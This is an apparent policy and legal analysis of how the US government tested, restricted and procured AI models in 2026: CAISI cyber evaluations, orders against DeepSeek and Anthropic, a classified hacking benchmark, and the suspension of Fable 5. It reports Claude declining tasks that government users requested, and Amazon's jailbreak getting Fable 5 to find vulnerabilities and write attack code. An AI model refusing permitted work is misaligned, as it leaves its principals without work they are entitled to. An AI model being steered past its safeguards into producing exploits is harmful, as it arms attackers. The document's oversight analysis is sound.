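Kimi K3 was the most capable of the group at cyberattack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41. On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed one of its ten runs. With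 so few runs, the 95% range for its success rate is about 2% to 40%.

Both July publications came out after officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so the halt was less complete than accounts of it suggest, at least for Chinese models.

### Limits of the tests

CAISI ran the DeepSeek and GLM models on its own servers from downloaded weights. It warned that the companies' online services might behave differently, especially on security and safeguards. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the first evaluation also used downloaded weights. These tests could not show where DeepSeek's service stores a user's data or who can read it.

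CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only by changing prompts, not by altering the weights, so the results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. In the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so their scores do not describe the public versions.

Small differences in score deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with UK AISI, which both called preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

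### Powers over foreign technology and federal purchases

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019 under IEEPA, lets the Commerce Secretary block or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The implementing rules (15 CFR part 791) name China as a foreign adversary. The Secretary must also find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans.

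The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the government's own systems. The interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates suppliers and recommends exclusion or removal. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that the Homeland Security Secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject the recommendation. The first order, against a Swiss software company, came only in September 2025. Another part of the Act, section 4713 of title 41, U.S. Code, lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without waiting for the Council.

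Section 3252 of title 10 gives the Defense Department an older and narrower power. It covers purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces.

| Power | Trigger | Notice and response | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13873 and part 791 | A supplier tied to a foreign adversary, and an undue or unacceptable risk | An initial determination, then 30 days to respond | An ordinary lawsuit against the agency |
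| Supply Chain Security Act, order after a Council recommendation | A supply chain risk to federal systems | Notice of the recommendation, then 30 days to respond | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 | A supply chain risk in the agency's own purchases, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Normally 30 days to respond, but in urgent cases the agency can act first | The same |
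| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | No advance hearing required | Barred if the department lawfully limits disclosure of its reasons |

CAISI's results fit the Commerce power best. "Unacceptable risk" is a broad phrase, and the rules allow the Secretary to consider almost any relevant information. The power also extends to private companies, whereas the purchasing laws affect them only when they work for the government. There are also unusually few steps between a test and a decision, because CAISI's sister agency, BIS, runs the programme.

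Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, and a NIST press release quotes him as saying that they show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement resembles the conclusion of a risk determination, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a formal decision under these rules against a Chinese AI model. It used them in June 2024 for a comparable ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

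Open weights are harder to restrict than antivirus software. Kaspersky's customers depended on updates from the company, so a ban on updates made its product useless within months. An American company that has already downloaded GLM-5.2 needs nothing more from Z.ai. The rules do cover the "use" of foreign technology, and the government could argue that Z.ai keeps an interest in the model through its licence. But a company running a free copy on its own computers could reasonably answer that the licence does not give Z.ai the foreign interest IEEPA requires.

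### The orders against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that the government is known to have excluded from its purchases. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order covering civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the same date, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter 26 June. Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built with its models, and remove them from their systems. Private businesses and individuals could keep using them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

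The public learned of the order only when the notice appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. Contractors then had to look for DeepSeek in anything they had supplied or used for civilian agencies and report what they found within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), but that window had closed four weeks before the notice appeared. The agencies had presumably received the order earlier, but a contractor that wanted an agency to request an exception would have learned of the deadline too late.

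Most of Mullin's reasons concerned the supplier and its online service. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to it, and federal employees could reveal sensitive information in their prompts. Mullin also cited critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes those findings to NowSecure, a private security company. The department added that the models might contain malware and could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

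No agency is publicly known to have based a formal determination on a CAISI evaluation. The DeepSeek order comes closest, since CAISI had tested the security of DeepSeek's models ten months earlier. Press accounts of Mullin's reasons do not mention CAISI, but the Security Council does not publish its recommendations, so the Council may have used CAISI's results. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither order gives details of its reasons.

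CAISI's evidence would have helped justify the part of the order that Mullin's main reasons support least, the requirement that agencies remove even American companies' products if they use DeepSeek's models. If an American software company runs DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia, no prompts need to travel to China and nobody has to install the iPhone app. The danger of storing data in China does not justify removing that company's product, but a high rate of agent hijacking might, because the weakness is in the model wherever it runs. The department would have needed to test the particular product, since its developer may have added defences and an agency might be using a newer DeepSeek model than R1-0528.

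The choice of company also suggests that capability had little to do with the decision. The day before Mullin signed, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at cyberattack. Neither model comes from DeepSeek, so an agency could still use both under the civilian order. Leaving them out is defensible under the Act, which protects the government from products that might be used against it. A model's skill at attacking other networks does not by itself threaten the agency that installs it.

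### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had already used the Supply Chain Security Act against an American developer while the Act was being prepared for use against a Chinese one. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

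Accounts date the designation to either February or March 2026 because they refer to different events. Hegseth announced his directive on 27 February. The government made the formal designations in March, under both 10 U.S.C. 3252 and section 4713, and the courts reviewed those designations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives the March date.

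Accounts of the two rulings do not describe any capability evaluation as a basis for the designations. The military wanted Claude for its abilities, but the department objected that Claude might refuse to do what it was told.

The government had a serious argument. A commander who relies on software during an operation needs to know that it will work, and cannot be sure of that if the supplier objects to some lawful uses and can train the model to refuse them. This is true even when the supplier acts openly and in good faith. The department could point to occasions when Claude had declined tasks that government users requested. It also had a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to the court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, an Anthropic executive's concerns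 about that mission raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier. It less clearly justifies a designation, because that also limits what other defence contractors may use in their work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government kept using its special version of Claude after calling the risk urgent.

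### Two statutes in two courts

District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. She held that the designation under section 3252 was invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her permanent injunction remained in place in the autumn, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, which reported no known further action in that case.

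On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews orders under the Supply Chain Security Act, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the special version after delivery, but Katsas considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

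The statutory dispute was over the Act's definition of the risk, which is that a person "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the last phrase covers only malicious conduct like the earlier examples. The court disagreed and required no finding of malice. The grammar gives the majority some support, since "maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs. But sabotage is hostile by nature, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific ones. If "otherwise manipulate" covers any supplier that shapes what its product will do, the definition applies to nearly every software company.

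Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She argued that Congress wrote the Act against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and section 4713 to any person. Their constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also calls the sanctions retaliation. Katsas found instead that the government was responding to the failed negotiations. The appeals court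 accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but saw no causal link between them and the designation.

The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's claim that it had been denied a fair process. According to MeriTalk, the majority noted that the department promptly gave the company its reasons and let it contest them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the court also excused the lack of an earlier hearing because of wartime urgency.

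By mid-November, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Until that court or a higher one changes the result, the section 4713 designation stands, whatever happens to the designation challenged in California. The National Law Review article advises defence contractors to treat the remaining designation as an active requirement, although some press accounts described Lin's injunction as lifting the entire ban.

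### Evidence and the purchasing laws

How the purchasing laws apply depends on whether the government can trust a supplier and its product. A high score on cyberattack tests is weak evidence about this, while hijacking tests and refusal rates are much better. CAISI had directly relevant results for DeepSeek, but nobody has shown that an agency used them in a formal decision. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of a contract dispute, some past refusals and the possibility of later updates, and an appeals court accepted these grounds as sufficient.

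A test could have improved the Anthropic decision. The department could have given Claude several hundred lawful military tasks, counted the refusals, and repeated the test after each update. The court could then have compared the department's fear with a measured refusal rate. A high rate on urgent tasks would have supported the claim that the model was unreliable, while a low rate would have made a less drastic remedy look reasonable. The test would not have settled whether Anthropic might change the model later, because that depends on the contract and the company's intentions.

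Officials may have little incentive to publish careful evaluations. Courts give them wide latitude on national security, and a published test gives a supplier's lawyers much more to challenge than an unexplained order does, including its sample sizes and methods. If judges continue to accept thin evidence, an agency might reasonably conclude that a careful evaluation adds legal risk.

The purchasing laws also do not address most of the danger from open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes breaches of South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from an American agency's computers would not have stopped that attacker. The Commerce rules would not have either, because they can restrict Americans but cannot recall weights that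 people abroad have already downloaded.

The House report uses government evaluations in its case for wider restrictions, citing NIST's assessment that a Zhipu model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Its two Republican chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Congress can act on such evidence without satisfying any existing trigger, and the China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670) is an attempt to legislate such restrictions directly.

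A law of that kind would still need a workable definition of a Chinese model. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The committees warn that people can adapt and rename such models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. A ban on only the original developer's products would miss many of these, but extending it to everything derived from them would require companies to trace the origins of software, which even its makers may not know.

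## The June 2026 executive order and its classified benchmark

Testing unreleased American models still required their developers' consent. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 tried to make such cooperation routine but voluntary for models with strong hacking abilities.

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft of the order would have made pre-release review mandatory. In May, President Trump declined to sign a draft that gave the government 90 days of access to each model. The version he signed allows 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites press reports that David Sacks helped persuade him to delay and dropped his opposition once the access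 period was shortened.

### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". By the same date, they had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Secretary on both.

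The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and Defense Department officials. The Commerce Department is not on this second list, even though CAISI, which is part of the department, has experience testing AI models.

The order is usually read as having the director both set the threshold and decide whether each model meets it. That is probably right, since the same section invites developers to ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. But the drafting is slightly ambiguous. The phrase "such a determination" comes straight after the words about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the director only sets the threshold, and nobody in particular applies it to a given model.

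Under President Biden's reporting scheme, companies could calculate in advance whether they would pass the computing threshold. Ropes & Gray warns that with a classified benchmark, developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the criteria. However, the benchmark is a much more direct measure of the danger than computing power is.

### Thirty days and the trusted partners

A developer that takes part first asks the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure before attackers get similar tools.

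The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for the partner stage and has no provision on public release. It also seems to set no time limit on the first stage, because the 30-day limit applies to covered models and the agencies must do some testing to find out whether a model is covered. A developer could spend much longer than a month in the process, though it could also leave at any point.

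If the agencies have not finished after 30 days, or disagree with the developer about how to fix a problem, the order provides no next step. The Brennan Center concluded that developers could apparently release their models despite the government's concerns.

The order also has no criteria for choosing a trusted partner. Early access lets a bank, for example, find and fix its own flaws while its competitors wait. Ropes & Gray expects this to create tiers of companies, with some getting the most capable models first.

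### The legal effect of a designation

The order defines "covered frontier model" only "for the purposes of this order". Outside section 3, it uses the term once, when it directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get access to these models where appropriate. A designation is therefore partly a recommendation to defenders. It does not oblige the developer to do anything or change who the developer can lawfully sell the model to.

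Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but not from requiring a licence under a statute, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that some accounts describe. Section 5(a) expressly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department relied on export control law to make Anthropic suspend two models.

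Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer facing a compulsory licence would therefore have to argue that the agency lacked the statutory power to impose it, not just that the agency had broken the order's promise of voluntariness.

A designation could still serve as evidence under another law. BIS, for instance, could cite it to support an export control. But another official would have to make a separate determination under that law, and the benchmark, like AISI's cyber tests, would not show a foreign link or define the item to control.

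Contractual limits could also make it hard for BIS to use the results against a company that volunteered its model, as with CAISI's agreements. The order makes government access subject to "use" and nondisclosure requirements and to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with BIS.

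### Biological, chemical and nuclear abilities

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would fall below the threshold if its hacking ability were mediocre. Tests for that kind of danger still depend on CAISI's agreements with developers and any arrangements the Energy Department makes.

On 5 June, NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's plan for such tests. Within four days, the administration had created a formal path for findings about cyberattacks and removed the existing one for findings about weapons of mass destruction. The replacement text that the White House published names no biological, chemical or nuclear test.

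For the government's own use of AI, NSPM-11 calls for a computing facilities plan that includes an "AI test range" for national security work, if money is available. It also orders standard test methods, which must go to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Both officials are also consulted on designations, so they could keep the methods and the benchmark consistent. The joint red-team exercises with companies are part of an effort to protect American models from theft, including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation of a model on that model's answers.

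NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, a provision that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights for contractors. Agencies can waive this requirement for up to a year, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The Pentagon could therefore drop a company as a supplier and keep testing its models, if the company still agreed to provide them.

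### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

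Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then. This is odd because the order told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", though the companies may have commented on parts of it earlier. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

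Little else is public. The tests assess hacking ability, and Semafor's sources expected them to resemble evaluations already under way. The threshold, the models above it and the trusted partners are unknown. Fortune's source said only a handful of companies were present, so smaller developers have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms.

The framework exempts open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the companies they were considering an extension. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so a test must take place before release to change the outcome. An extension would still not cover Chinese developers, who are unlikely to submit their models voluntarily to an American intelligence agency.

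The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and Protect Democracy's lawsuit had not produced the key documents. No disclosure appears to have followed. Officials met AI companies on 3 December, but the White House's account of the meeting, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concerned a separate voluntary accord from September, under which companies monitor their own models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the accord's scope includes biosecurity and chemical threats, but the accord does not add them to the NSA's benchmark.

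### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The release of GPT-5.6 tested voluntary review before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect tight limits.

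The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

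Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Both details come from The Information, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

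On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording implies less government control than approval of each customer would, and leaves unclear whether the government rejected anyone.

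OpenAI's own tests gave some grounds for caution. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "critical" cyber level in its internal safety rules, though it conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

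CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) lists biology among the abilities that drew federal scrutiny, along with coding and cybersecurity, so the review apparently covered more than the order's benchmark. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

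| Stage | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | By the NSA's director, against a classified threshold | None reported; the threshold was not due until 1 August |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Previews for about a month before 26 June |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | About 20 companies, reportedly with government approval of each |
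| Public release | No provision | 9 July, after 13 days of limited preview and more CAISI tests |

The episode broadly followed the order, with the government getting access first and selected partners second. But the order has no provision for the government to limit the number of partners or keep a model from the public while officials run more tests.

No official appears to have named a statute as the basis for the request. The order could not serve as the basis either, since section 3 disclaims any power of preclearance. The government did not strictly need a legal basis, because officials may ask a company to do anything it is free to do. It is harder to say whether OpenAI was free to refuse.

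Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department, which is run by the official who warned Altman, had forced Anthropic's models off the market. None of the accounts mentions a threat to do the same to OpenAI. But the Brennan Center had observed on 16 June that developers knew they might face legal and financial backlash for going ahead without the government's approval.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It also had a commercial reason to agree to the request, since it believed a short preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks. The request was probably lawful, and OpenAI probably had no sensible alternative to accepting it. Because there was no order, a court had nothing to review, and an American company left off the partner list had no formal decision to challenge and no stated reasons to examine.

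### Arguments for a voluntary, classified process

A voluntary process lets the government review a model before release without needing a licensing power, which Congress has never clearly granted. A compulsory process under existing law might have been in litigation for its first year. The Congressional Research Service compares early review of advanced models to the oversight of other technologies with civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors, and notes that early review may reveal vulnerabilities and ways to misuse the models sooner.

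Classifying the benchmark lets the NSA use what it knows about attacks on real defences and makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the deadlines, the rules on how agencies may use results and the criteria for trusted partners without helping an attacker.

### Objections

The Congressional Research Service points out that dangerous models could escape the voluntary review if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies set narrow criteria, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

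The agencies may also lack the people to do the work. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The order relies on existing appropriations.

Other critics worry that the process will become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large companies join the voluntary scheme, it will become a standard the rest must meet, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving the government a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives that fear some basis.

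The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more specifically that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark rewards the wrong skills, for instance, the director would apply it consistently and see no sign of a problem. A developer whose model is wrongly designated can at least object or withdraw, but if the benchmark misses a dangerous model, outsiders may learn of it only from an attack.

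The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Using these assessors would add time and expense to a 30-day process, though the Federation considers both manageable.

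The proposal would solve only part of the problem. These centres are independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work and includes the NSA. An assessor from CAISI or an Energy Department national laboratory would be more independent of the official whose judgement it was checking.

The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would be easier to adopt because it would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A hospital or software company that the government turned away could also use the criteria to contest the decision.

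## The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give users abroad, or foreign nationals anywhere, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for all users that evening, three days after launching them. The order followed a report from Amazon that its researchers had found a jailbreak. When officials later asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the company had this recent example of what the government could do to a developer.

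Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving organisations early access so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April and which AISI tested on its cyber ranges, is a different model from Mythos 5.

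### Government access before the launch

The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. The total does not show the US government's share. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic gave the government notice of the 9 June release several times and that the government did not object.

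Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's choices about who could use Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

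The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted controls before anyone had reported the jailbreak, and Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

### Amazon's warning

By 11 June, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Fable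 5's.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. He had been leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger to the financial system. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has published what those companies said, so the government may have had evidence beyond Amazon's.

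It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it had little financial reason to invent a problem. But it also develops its own models and sells cloud services to the government. These interests are a good reason to have someone else repeat the test, but not to dismiss Amazon's report.

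### Ninety minutes and a letter

Sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details of the threat.

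Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Only removal was realistic in ninety minutes. To make the eventual fix, Anthropic had to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and it did not announce the fix until 30 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the deadline. By about 10 pm, both models were offline.

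Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposed a licence requirement immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country, including to foreign people on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald says he cited a fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the danger without giving facts to support it.

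Officials had raised the jailbreak with Anthropic in conversation, but the letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Whether export control law allowed the order is also disputed.

### Why everyone lost access

The order covered every user abroad and every foreign national inside the United States. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. So blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough to comply, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

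Checking only the customer company, and not its individual users, would not have solved this either. Legion, which later sued over the order, is based in the United States but employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). An American hospital or bank would have needed to know the nationality of everyone with a login.

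Anthropic also had to block access for its own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the model's weights could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American partners that could vouch for each employee. But the order took effect immediately, and a mistake could have led to prosecution, so switching both models off for everyone was the safe choice. Other Claude models stayed available. The worldwide shutdown probably did not surprise the government, because officials had demanded the removal of both models that afternoon.

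### The administration's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks described a grave flaw that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

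Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. The company argued that the abilities demonstrated were widely available from other models, and that recalling a product over such a flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to every developer.

Both sides agree that Amazon got past a safeguard, officials asked Anthropic to act, Amodei argued that the problem was small, and the models were still running when the letter arrived. Neither side has released a record of the calls, so it is unproven whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw or only refused to withdraw the models. The later repair partly supports Sacks because it showed that Anthropic could block this technique, but the time it took makes the 90-minute deadline harder to defend.

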